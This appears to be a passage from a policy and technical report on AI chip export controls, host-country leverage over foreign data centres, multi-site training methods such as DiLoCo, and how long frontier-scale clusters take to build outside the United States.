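Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this could mean inspections, statements from the company or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who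 co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies supports his account.

In July, supporters moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

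Even if the bill passes this month, it will not change much soon. The version that a House committee passed in March gives Commerce a year to impose the first requirements (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). More advanced mechanisms could take about four years. Rehman objects that the bill's inspections would be "periodic" rather than surprise, so a smuggler would have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

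There is little doubt about where the chips at Stargate UAE and Narvik are. Location verification would help reveal that someone had moved chips from Abu Dhabi to China, and a sudden loss of contact would also be a warning. But location verification would not show which model the chips were training or stop them from running. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them.

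### What the host government can do

A host country's great advantage is physical access. Without US cooperation, its police can enter the building, its immigration service can refuse visas to foreign engineers, and its government can order the grid company to disconnect the site.

Norway's government would face more legal obstacles to taking over a data centre than the UAE's would. The constitution requires full compensation for expropriated property, and Nscale could go to court. In 2021 the state blocked the sale of Bergen Engines, a maker of ship engines, to a Russian-controlled company on security grounds, but blocking a sale is a much smaller step than taking over a data centre and running it.

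A European government can take control of a foreign-owned company quickly, but doing so may achieve little. In 2025 the Netherlands invoked an emergency law to take control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the country. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left European carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order within two months. A government that seized the Narvik site would likewise gain the building but not the foreign suppliers that support it.

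Data law is a weaker tool. European privacy rules apply in Norway, and the regulator could order a company to stop processing personal data, but such a case can take months, and the regulator cannot hand the machines to another user. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can also require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, so a Norwegian court and an American one could give Microsoft conflicting orders about the same servers.

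### How long a cut-off cluster would last

Chips keep working after their supplier withdraws. Nvidia's basic drivers and programming tools run without regular permission from the company, and a training run can use the same software version from start to finish. The operator would lose bug fixes and security updates, but it could reduce the security risk by isolating the cluster from the internet. Hardware failures would be harder to deal with.

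Meta published unusually detailed failure figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, a training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. These 220 failures equal 1.3% of the number of chips over 54 days, or about 9% a year.

Without replacements, the number of working chips would shrink at that rate. The losses could be greater in Nvidia's newer racks, where four chips share a tray, if technicians could not repair a tray after one chip failed. The table assumes a constant failure rate.

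| Time without replacements | Capacity lost, one chip per failure | Capacity lost, four chips per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 year | 9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 17% | 52% |
| 3 years | 24% | 66% |

The first column is more realistic for an operator that can move working parts from one tray to another. It may overstate the losses, because a restart fixes some faults. But Blackwell and Rubin racks are more complex than Meta's servers, and pumps, cables and network parts fail too. A stock of spare chips equal to 5% of the cluster would last a little over six months at Meta's failure rate.

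After sanctions cut Russian airlines off from Western manufacturers in 2022, the airlines kept hundreds of leased Western aircraft and stripped some for parts. Most of the fleet was still flying years later. An AI cluster should be easier to keep running without the manufacturer, because a chip failure doesn't endanger lives and the operator can leave out a broken chip.

A shortage of skilled engineers would matter sooner than a shortage of parts. If Blackwells failed as often as Meta's chips, a training run on the 101,000 expected in Stargate UAE's first phase would stop about every half hour. Software can handle most restarts. Meta's engineers needed to do major manual work only three times in the 54 days, but they had built the recovery system and knew the cluster well. A new team in Abu Dhabi, without Nvidia's help, could spend its first months learning to do the same.

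### Stargate UAE in the three stop cases

These cases assume that Stargate UAE's first 200 MW have opened.

If the leading US labs stopped voluntarily, OpenAI could use its chips to serve customers or give them up. If it gave them up, G42 could offer them to another developer, including an American company outside the five leading labs. US export rules would block only Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. A developer with a model ready could probably start within a few months of OpenAI's departure and would need 77 days for a 10^27 FLOP run.

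OpenAI also has financial reasons to consider Abu Dhabi's wishes. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are in talks to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. As investors, the funds could press OpenAI to release idle capacity, but they would also lose money if they forced it out.

Under a US government halt, OpenAI and Oracle would have to stop training within hours. The chips probably belong to G42, so the order would not automatically cover them. G42 could replace the operators and try to start its own training run, but it would risk losing its exemption and the roughly 1.8 million H100e of chips still to come for the rest of the gigawatt. American leverage will therefore weaken as those chips arrive. If G42 sold a majority stake to American companies, as it has discussed, the halt would probably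 cover the hardware too.

A halt with a cut-off would remove that incentive, since G42 would already have lost its future chips. A 10^28 FLOP run would take 771 days with only the first phase in place, and failures at Meta's rate would add about three months. The same run would take 96 days with the full gigawatt, and failures would add one to five days. A cut-off in 2027 would keep next-generation training runs out of practical reach, but one in 2028 might come too late to do so.

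The UAE would still have strong reasons to comply. Iran is threatening the site, so an Emirati government that defied Washington over AI training would risk its defence as well as its chip supply. That risk may restrain Abu Dhabi more than any licence condition, but it depends on the wider relationship between the UAE and the US, which could change.

### Narvik in the three stop cases

Once Narvik has its 30,000 Rubin chips, a voluntary stop by the five leading labs might have little effect there, because Microsoft is not one of them. Microsoft could use the site to train its own model or sublet it to another developer, and a 10^27 FLOP run would take 74 days. If OpenAI was using the chips through Microsoft, Microsoft would only need to reassign them to another user within its cloud.

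If the US government ordered a halt, Microsoft would have to stop at once. Nscale, a British company, could not simply give the capacity to another customer while Microsoft kept paying for it. If Microsoft left, Nscale could in principle rent the chips to Mistral, but it depends on Nvidia, which has invested in it, and on American customers for most of its planned business. The US government could probably secure Nscale's cooperation by asking informally, without changing any rule.

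A cut-off would mean treating Norway and the United Kingdom, both NATO allies, like hostile powers, so the US government would be more likely to negotiate. If the cut-off went ahead and chips failed at Meta's rate, Narvik would lose less than 2% of its chips during a 74-day run. A 10^28 FLOP run would take two years even without failures. No Norwegian developer has trained a model anywhere near this size, so a government that took over the site would need Mistral or another foreign partner to use it.

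### Does exporting clusters extend American control?

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) argues for exporting clusters. She says that countries that cannot buy American chips will look for other suppliers, and that China is spending heavily to become one. If the United States provides the machines, she argues, it gains influence over how others use them. She wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with less powerful clusters going to other partners. She also wants safeguards on the Gulf sites to prevent the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking American computing capacity.

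The opposing view is that the host of a cluster abroad can follow American rules for as long as that benefits it and break them when the hardware becomes valuable enough. McGuire's concern about Chinese access to the Gulf's chips supports this view. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers already stay close to the frontier by exploiting gaps in export controls, though it too favours exporting American AI to other countries.

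Egan's argument works well as long as the leading US labs keep advancing. If a host broke away, its cluster would fall further behind every month, and the host could not buy the next generation of chips. The threat of withholding new chips is credible, and the host has little to gain from breaking away.

A stop to AI training in the United States would change that calculation. Whether a cluster counts as frontier depends on what the leaders are doing, so a site that was safely behind could become one of the most powerful still training. Its chips would also keep their value for longer, because nobody in the United States would be training on better ones. The host would then weigh the loss of future American chips against a chance to train the world's most capable model.

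In those conditions, safeguards have to work without the host's continued goodwill. American operators help because replacing them takes time. Delivering chips in stages also helps. Location checks and customer screening help much less, since neither can stop a host from training a model on its own machines. The US government could also require that Americans keep control of part of the network or the spare parts, but no published licence term does so. If secret terms do, Egan's case is stronger than the public record suggests.

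## Training one model across several sites

A developer without a large enough cluster can spread a training run over several smaller ones. With dedicated fibre between the sites, training works much as it does on a single campus, and Google has trained a leading model across several buildings. Slower connections require a different training method, which has roughly matched ordinary training in tests with a few groups of chips and models of up to about 10 billion parameters. The largest runs over the internet have used about a thousandth as much compute as a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run.

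### What has to cross the distance

Chips that share one copy of a model exchange intermediate results within every layer. If a model had 100 layers and its chips exchanged results four times per layer, a 10-millisecond delay in each exchange would add 4 seconds to every pass through the model. A training step can include many passes, so developers normally keep each copy of the model within one site.

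With data parallelism, the sites need to communicate only once per step, to average their adjustments to the parameters. There is one adjustment per parameter, so the amount of data exchanged depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each site has processed.

For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, the adjustments to its parameters come to 16 terabits per step. Two sites that send each other their adjustments exchange 32 terabits per step, or 1.6 terabits per second if a step takes 20 seconds. With eight sites, each would have to send 28 terabits per step instead of 16.

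Larger batches would make the exchanges less frequent, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* extrapolates from published research that the largest useful batch grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. For a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP on 170 trillion tokens, that implies steps of about 16 seconds, so 20 seconds is a reasonable assumption.

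The speed of light matters much less than bandwidth. A signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through fibre, a negligible part of a 20-second training step.

### Dedicated fibre between campuses

A pair of optical fibres with 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each can carry about 51 terabits per second in each direction. It could transfer the trillion-parameter model's adjustments in about 0.3 seconds, which would slow training by less than 2% even if all the chips waited for the transfer. Ordinary synchronous training, in which every site finishes a step before any site starts the next, is therefore possible over long distances if the developer controls the fibre.

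Epoch AI worked out a much larger case, with 23 American sites on a 4,800 km network, totalling 10 GW. The sites could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, five times the highest threshold, in about 100 days. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each step would take about 5 seconds. To keep the delay below 5% of the step time, neighbouring sites would need connections of 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

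American companies already use or plan this approach over shorter distances. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large AI data centres, including Fairwater, to train models across regions.

The research firm SemiAnalysis ranks groups of connected campuses as well as individual ones. *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that the firm's top two groups are Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus sites have more than 1 GW of computing capacity but use only about half of it for AI.

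Developers still have reasons to prefer one campus. Each long connection adds a point of failure, saving and restarting the run is more complicated, and the fibre may need permits from several authorities. A new training method might also need more communication than the network can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to connect distant ones mainly when they cannot get enough power in one place. It also suggests that developers could add clusters to keep increasing training compute once runs reach the nine-month economic limit.

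### The DiLoCo algorithm

Sites without such fibre can exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same copy of the model, θ.
2. Site *i* trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps, typically between 30 and 500, without contacting the others. Its copy is now θᵢ.
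3. The site calculates the total change over the round, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average their changes to get Δ.
5. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site receives the new copy for the next round.

The outer optimiser keeps a running total of earlier changes and moves the model further in directions that successive rounds share. This technique, called Nesterov momentum, matters because simply averaging the sites' models performed poorly in the original experiments.

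For the trillion-parameter model, exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the average traffic from 1.6 terabits to 16 gigabits per second. A 16-gigabit link is enough only if the transfer can be spread over all 100 steps. If the chips have to wait for the transfer to finish, the link must be much faster to keep them from sitting idle for long.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a 671-billion-parameter model across several sites, with 20-second steps. Keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required 687 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 72 with DiLoCo, when the sites exchanged data every 100 steps. The required bandwidth fell only about tenfold, although the sites exchanged data 100 times less often. If the chips could sit idle half the time, DiLoCo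 needed only 4.3 gigabits per second.

### Streaming, compression and asynchronous training

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes to reduce the time sites spend waiting. The sites exchange a few layers at a time instead of the whole model. They continue training while the data is in transit and apply the update when it arrives. They also compress each number they send to 4 bits, which would reduce the trillion-parameter model's average traffic to about 4 gigabits per second.

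The Streaming DiLoCo paper reports a test in which a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as with ordinary training while exchanging 400 times less data. It calculates that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training. DiLoCo must also store a second copy of the model and the outer optimiser's running total, which would increase memory use by two-thirds. With streaming, most of this can stay in the servers' ordinary memory, so a 100-billion-parameter model would need only about 2% more memory on the AI chips.

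Updates can be compressed only so far before the model gets worse. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google DeepMind and Google Research found that 4-bit updates raised a two-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo, the method behind the largest training run over the internet in 2026, sends only the most important changes. Methods of this kind often store what they leave out and add it to a later update, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

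Google's main change was to stop the sites from waiting for each other. Each group of chips trains at its own pace, and a central program collects one of 24 parts of the model at every step. It waits briefly for slower groups, then updates that part with whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails can rejoin later with a recent copy of the model from another group.

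Dividing the chips into independent groups helps with reliability as well as distance. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised that to 88%.

The groups can also use different chips, because they exchange only parts of the model, not intermediate results. The team trained a two-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips, one 18% slower than the other, and added further random differences in speed. The run lost no time, and the model's quality was about the same as when every group waited for the slowest. Google designed both generations, so this is limited evidence that a run could combine Huawei's chips with Nvidia's.

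*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies of the model differ slightly instead of making them identical after every round. In its experiments, the chips spent more of their time computing, and the models trained about as well as with DiLoCo.

### How much quality is lost

The table compares low-communication methods with ordinary training using the same amount of compute. Most of these experiments used groups of chips to simulate distant sites. Perplexity, like loss, is lower for better models.

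| Study | Parameters | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Result, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | 500 | Perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | Same loss |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | Loss 1.1% higher |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | Loss 0.19% lower |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | Loss 0.29% higher |
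| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | Text score 68.0, against 67.8; image score 55.3, against 56.2 |

Training across two sites therefore barely reduces model quality, and training across four reduces it only slightly. By Charles and colleagues' relation between model size and loss, a 0.29% higher loss is equivalent to losing about 6% of the training compute. The increase in loss also shrinks as models grow. With eight groups, it fell from 3.9% for a 35-million-parameter model to 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion.

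Epoch AI calculates from the same study that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as one. Countries and companies with large clusters would be joining only a handful of sites, so the lower penalties are more relevant to them.

The weakness of this evidence is its small scale. Training the largest model in Charles and colleagues' study took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and a 10^27 FLOP run would take more than 80,000 times as much. The trend with model size is encouraging, but a developer relying on it would be extrapolating a long way.

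Google has also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training ran more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same kind of network. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large ordinary run would have reserved more bandwidth. The stronger result is that training across the regions was about as fast as training in a single data centre.

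### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The community runs are much smaller, but they have tested low-communication methods on less reliable machines and connections.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit updates every 100 steps. The computers trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 7 minutes. Covenant-72B, from 2026, was trained with SparseLoCo, and participants could join or leave during the run. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the model as broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in data centres. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that Covenant-72B scored well above INTELLECT-1.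 This is to be expected, since it has seven times as many parameters.

Pluralis Research divides the model itself among participants, so no participant needs enough memory to hold all of it. Its open run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026, according to *Agora* (2026). The run's average speed matched that of about 15 H100s at 30% utilisation.

The FLOP figure for Covenant-72B comes from the six-FLOP rule. The last three columns show how many times larger each threshold is than the run.

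| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 1 trillion | 4.3 × 10^23 | 1,200 | 2,300 | 23,000 |

Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the compute used in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table exceeded that range, so growth may have slowed. These runs mainly lack chips. The network that trained Covenant-72B was the largest active one Epoch AI found, and a 10^27 FLOP run would take 35 years at the speed Epoch AI measured for it.

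Volunteers could supply more computing power. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have invested about $30 billion in equipment, which Epoch AI estimates would pay for an AI site capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training network would need a comparable source of money.

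### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks. A site needs only a copy of the model to do this and can work without contacting the others. It then sends its attempts to a central site, which can score them and adjust the model. The attempts are text, so they are tiny compared with an update to every parameter.

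The other sites still need new copies of the model, but not immediately. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the model that generates the attempts can be several steps out of date, often two to five, so a site can keep working while it downloads the next version. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 computers took part, and those generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. The run started from a finished model, so it did not test pretraining. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

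A country with one large cluster and many small ones could therefore pretrain on the large one and generate attempts on the small ones. China's H20s would be well suited to generating attempts because they have fast memory.

### China's 2,000-kilometre network

In December 2025, China opened a research network that connects about 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical links. It joins computing centres spread over about 2,000 km. The network's director, Liu Yunjie, told state media that these centres can work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single centre, according to Gizmodo (2025).

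The network's best-documented result is a file transfer. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the network moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, which works out to an average of 100 gigabits per second. Tom's Hardware puts the distance at 1,000 km and describes the network as experimental.

At 100 gigabits per second, each site would take 160 seconds to send its updates for a trillion-parameter model. Particle.news' *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency* gives a training step time of about 16 seconds for very large models. If the sites exchanged updates after every step and waited for them to arrive, the chips would compute only 9% of the time. To reach 98%, the exchange would have to take about a third of a second. That would require 49 terabits per second, almost all the capacity of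 a modern fibre pair.

The claim could still be true. The network may have far more capacity than one file transfer used, and its operators may have tested smaller models. *China unveils largest AI supercomputer* (Aliyeva, 2025) refers to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which would need less bandwidth. If the sites used DiLoCo and exchanged updates every 100 steps, even 100 gigabits per second would be enough, because the 160-second transfer could run during 1,600 seconds of training.

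Checking the claim would require knowing the model's size, the number of chips at each site and how often the sites exchanged updates. The percentage also compares several sites with one, so it would look just as good even if the single site used its chips badly. The claim is technically plausible, but it is weak evidence that China can run frontier training across 2,000 km.

### Joining Horinger and Ulanqab

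Huawei's Horinger site and VNET's Ulanqab campus are only about 130 km apart. Together they have an estimated 204,000 H100e, slightly more than the 195,000 needed for a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days with 8-bit training. But the Ascend 910C has to train in 16-bit, so at 30% utilisation the two sites would need about 191 days. They could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 96 days, which neither could do alone.

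Connecting the sites would be the easy part. At the US prices Epoch AI gives, a 200 km cable with 120 fibre pairs would cost about $12 million to make and install. Four of those pairs could carry the updates for a ten-trillion-parameter model in less than a second. With DiLoCo and 4-bit compression, traffic would average only about 40 gigabits per second, so the sites could probably use existing lines.

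Ulanqab has about 60% of the combined capacity, so in synchronous training it would process about that share of each batch. Both sites mainly use 910Cs, which avoids most of the difficulty of mixing chips.

Failures would be harder to manage. The two sites have roughly 270,000 chips between them. If the run made progress only 40 to 75% of the time, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume for large Ascend clusters, 10^27 FLOP would take 8.5 to almost 16 months. Dividing the chips into independent groups would help, but Huawei would have to build or adapt the software for its own chips. In Decoupled DiLoCo's simulation of 300,000 chips, useful time rose from 80% with one group to 88% with two and 96% with eight.

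The largest obstacle is that one developer would need to control the chips at both sites for at least six months. Huawei probably rents Horinger's chips to many customers, while ByteDance may own and use Ulanqab's. These users would have to move their work elsewhere while AI chips are scarce. The Chinese government could order them to, but unless ByteDance ran the project itself, this would take capacity from one of the country's leading AI developers.

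A pair of sites with the same owner and customer would avoid that problem. Nscale plans to supply Microsoft with about 265,000 H100e at Narvik in Norway and 583,000 at Sines in Portugal. If both are finished, together they could complete a 10^28 FLOP run in about seven and a half months at 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 11 months for Sines alone. The distance would add only about 25 milliseconds to each message, and tests with two groups suggest little or no loss of model quality.

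## How long a new frontier-scale cluster takes to build outside the United States

A developer that can neither rent a large cluster nor combine smaller ones has to build its own. At the best-measured sites outside the United States, the first AI building opened 15 to 20 months after construction began, and the only campus to pass 400 MW took 40 months to do so. A follower that started in December 2026 with money and permits already secured could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in late 2027 if it built as fast as SpaceXAI, or in early 2030 if it matched the slower builds abroad. A 10^28 FLOP run could end between mid-2028 and August 2030, if the follower accepted a nine-month run on a smaller cluster.

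### The stages of a build

The times below are approximate. Most stages overlap, so the slowest chain of work determines the total time, which is much shorter than the sum of the stages.

| Stage | Usual time | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Months to several years | Grid application, equipment orders |
| Grid connection | One year to more than seven | Everything before the chips need power |
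| On-site gas generation | Under a year if turbines are available | Building |
| Building shell | About a year | Grid work, all orders |
| Cooling and transformers | Months to install, up to three years to arrive | Building |
| Chips | A few months to more than a year | Everything before fit-out |
| Fit-out (racks, cables, network) | Three to five months | Work on later buildings |
| Testing | One to three months | Work on later buildings |

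At VNET's first building at Ulanqab, workers cleared the land in March 2024 and had the chillers in place by February 2025, before the roof was complete. They finished the structure in April, and Epoch AI assumes that the building opened three months later, after fit-out. For American sites, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if cooling or power is missing. Many published opening dates are therefore estimates, made by adding a standard allowance to the date the roof was finished, and could be wrong by a few months.

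A data center can also stay unopened long after its shell is finished. Building 4 at Huawei's Horinger site was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, according to Epoch AI, but it did not open until about May 2026. The missing towers explain part of the delay, and a chip shortage may explain some of it too.

A follower does not need all the money at the start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) attributes about two-thirds of a typical site's cost to computing hardware, which the owner can buy during construction. But if the owner orders too late, the building may be finished before the hardware arrives.

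### Measured histories

The table shows IT power and the number of months from land clearing or the nearest known date. Most figures come from Epoch AI. The dates for Zhangbei and CoreWeave's Norwegian site come from a copy of Epoch AI's dataset published by the visualisation group Globaia.

| Site | Start | First stage | Months | Later stage | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | Oct 2023 | 42 MW, Jun 2025 | 20 | 170 MW, Aug 2026 | 34 |
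| VNET Ulanqab, China | Mar 2024 | 38 MW, Jul 2025 | 15 | 221 MW, Dec 2025 | 20 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China (refit) | Jul 2024 | 85 MW, Sep 2025 | 14 | 169 MW, Jan 2026 | 17 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Jun 2023 | 50 MW, by Dec 2024 | 19 or less | 473 MW, Oct 2026 | 40 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | By Jan 2024 | 42 MW, Jul 2025 | 18 or more | None | – |
| Stargate UAE (projected) | Jun 2025 | 200 MW, Dec 2026 | 18 | 1,000 MW, Jan 2028 | 31 |
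| Ajman, UAE | Announced Oct 2024 | First phase, due Dec 2026 | 26 | None | – |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Feb 2025 | About 240 MW, Oct 2025 | 8 | 946 MW, Jul 2026 | 16 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Spring 2024 | About 100 MW, Sep 2025 | 15–17 | 824 MW, Nov 2026 | 29–31 |

Horinger's buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. A similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days, or 18 months. Epoch AI averages the two to predict that Horinger's Building 6, which was under construction in August 2026, will open in February 2028.

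Epoch AI describes VNET's first five buildings as taking roughly a year each, but by its dates, Building 1 took 15 months and Building 2 took 19. The four western buildings are slower. VNET cleared their land in late 2024, and only one looked likely to open by the end of 2026. The others may take nearly three years.

Nusajaya took 32 months to reach 240 MW but only eight more to almost double that, because construction of the last four buildings was already well advanced when the previous four opened. Two other sites have also grown in bursts, according to Epoch AI. Oracle's site at Batam, Indonesia, went from 40,000 to 84,000 H100e between May 2025 and April 2026. The Sines campus in Portugal had no AI chips running in October 2024 and about 32,000 H100e in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects 470,000 by the end of September 2027.

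The Ajman site shows that announced dates can slip. In October 2024, Khazna expected it to open by the third quarter of 2025, according to The National (2024). Data Center Dynamics now gives December 2026 for the first phase, a delay of more than a year on a project planned to take about one year. Stargate UAE has the same builder, so its projected 18 months may also be optimistic.

No site outside the United States has been built nearly as fast as the fastest American ones. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, SpaceXAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days after others told the company it would take two years. The article adds that, for Colossus 2, the company bought an existing warehouse and installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

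Even so, the early forecasts for Colossus 2 were too optimistic. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a SemiAnalysis report that 200 MW was running after six months and that a gigawatt was possible three months later. Epoch AI's estimates put the first working chips a month later than SemiAnalysis did, and the gigawatt in mid-2026.

Most American projects are much slower than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that five Stargate sites of 1.2 to 2.2 GW, which broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026, will be complete in late 2028. Each would take about three years, close to the 31 months projected for Stargate UAE. Colossus 2 shows how fast a cluster can physically be built, but it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary developer will take in any country.

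### What sets the pace in each region

In Europe, the main constraint on build time is usually the grid connection. A large new connection in an established hub such as London, Frankfurt or Amsterdam can take seven years or more. The lack of one has delayed the Loughton site by years. CoreWeave's Norwegian site opened on time because it expanded an existing campus with hydropower nearby.

National electricity supply is less of a problem. A cluster of Rubin chips able to complete a 10^28 FLOP run in 100 days would draw about 900 MW including cooling, roughly 1.5% of France's average generation and 3% of the United Kingdom's. The difficulty is delivering that much power to one site. Some grid operators could connect a site sooner if it agreed to cut its consumption at peak times, typically for 1 to 5% of the year. Losing 5% of the time would add only about five days to a 100-day training run.

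In China, the supply of chips determines how quickly a cluster can be built, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many Ascends Huawei can make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Gulf projects have land, money and gas, so the timetable depends more on US export licences for chips. G42's first approval came six months after the Abu Dhabi campus launched. Its licence exemption expires in April 2027, before chips would arrive for a building started this month, so a new project there would depend on a renewal.

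Malaysia had no problem with licences or bank loans until November, when the remote-access rule made both harder to get. South Korea's main constraints are grid power and a shortage of construction workers.

### Who is first in the queue for equipment

A site that cannot wait for a grid connection can generate its own power, but gas turbines also have a waiting list. GE Vernova, the largest maker, had sold nearly all its large turbines through 2028 by the end of 2025, so a follower ordering one now would probably wait until 2029 or later. Smaller and rented turbines arrive sooner, but American AI companies have taken many of them. According to Cleanview, SpaceXAI has reserved about 1,140 MW from the rental company Solaris, or 67% of Solaris's order book. SpaceXAI has also ordered 1,900 MW from South Korea's Doosan.

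This matters less for a small cluster. Three 35 MW turbines of the model SpaceXAI uses could power a site, including its cooling, that can complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days with Rubin chips. The 10^28 site would need 26 turbines.

Transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use, are another bottleneck. In mid-2025, American buyers waited about two and a half years on average for a large one. Utilities and cloud companies that reserve factory capacity years ahead get theirs first. China and South Korea have large transformer industries, so developers there should wait less than those in Europe or the Gulf.

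A follower effectively depends on Nvidia for access to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Samsung has already sold its memory for 2027, and Nvidia is the largest customer of the packaging plants in Taiwan. The follower therefore has to persuade Nvidia to supply it with finished chips before Microsoft, Meta or Oracle, which order far more.

That is realistic for the two lower thresholds. A 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days takes about 22,000 Rubin GPUs, fewer than the 30,000 Nscale has promised Microsoft at Narvik. A 10^28 FLOP run in the same time takes about 222,000, and only a government or a very large company could expect to get that many within a year or two.

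### A moving target

The largest American sites keep growing while the follower builds. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found a doubling time of nine months in data from 2019 to 2025.

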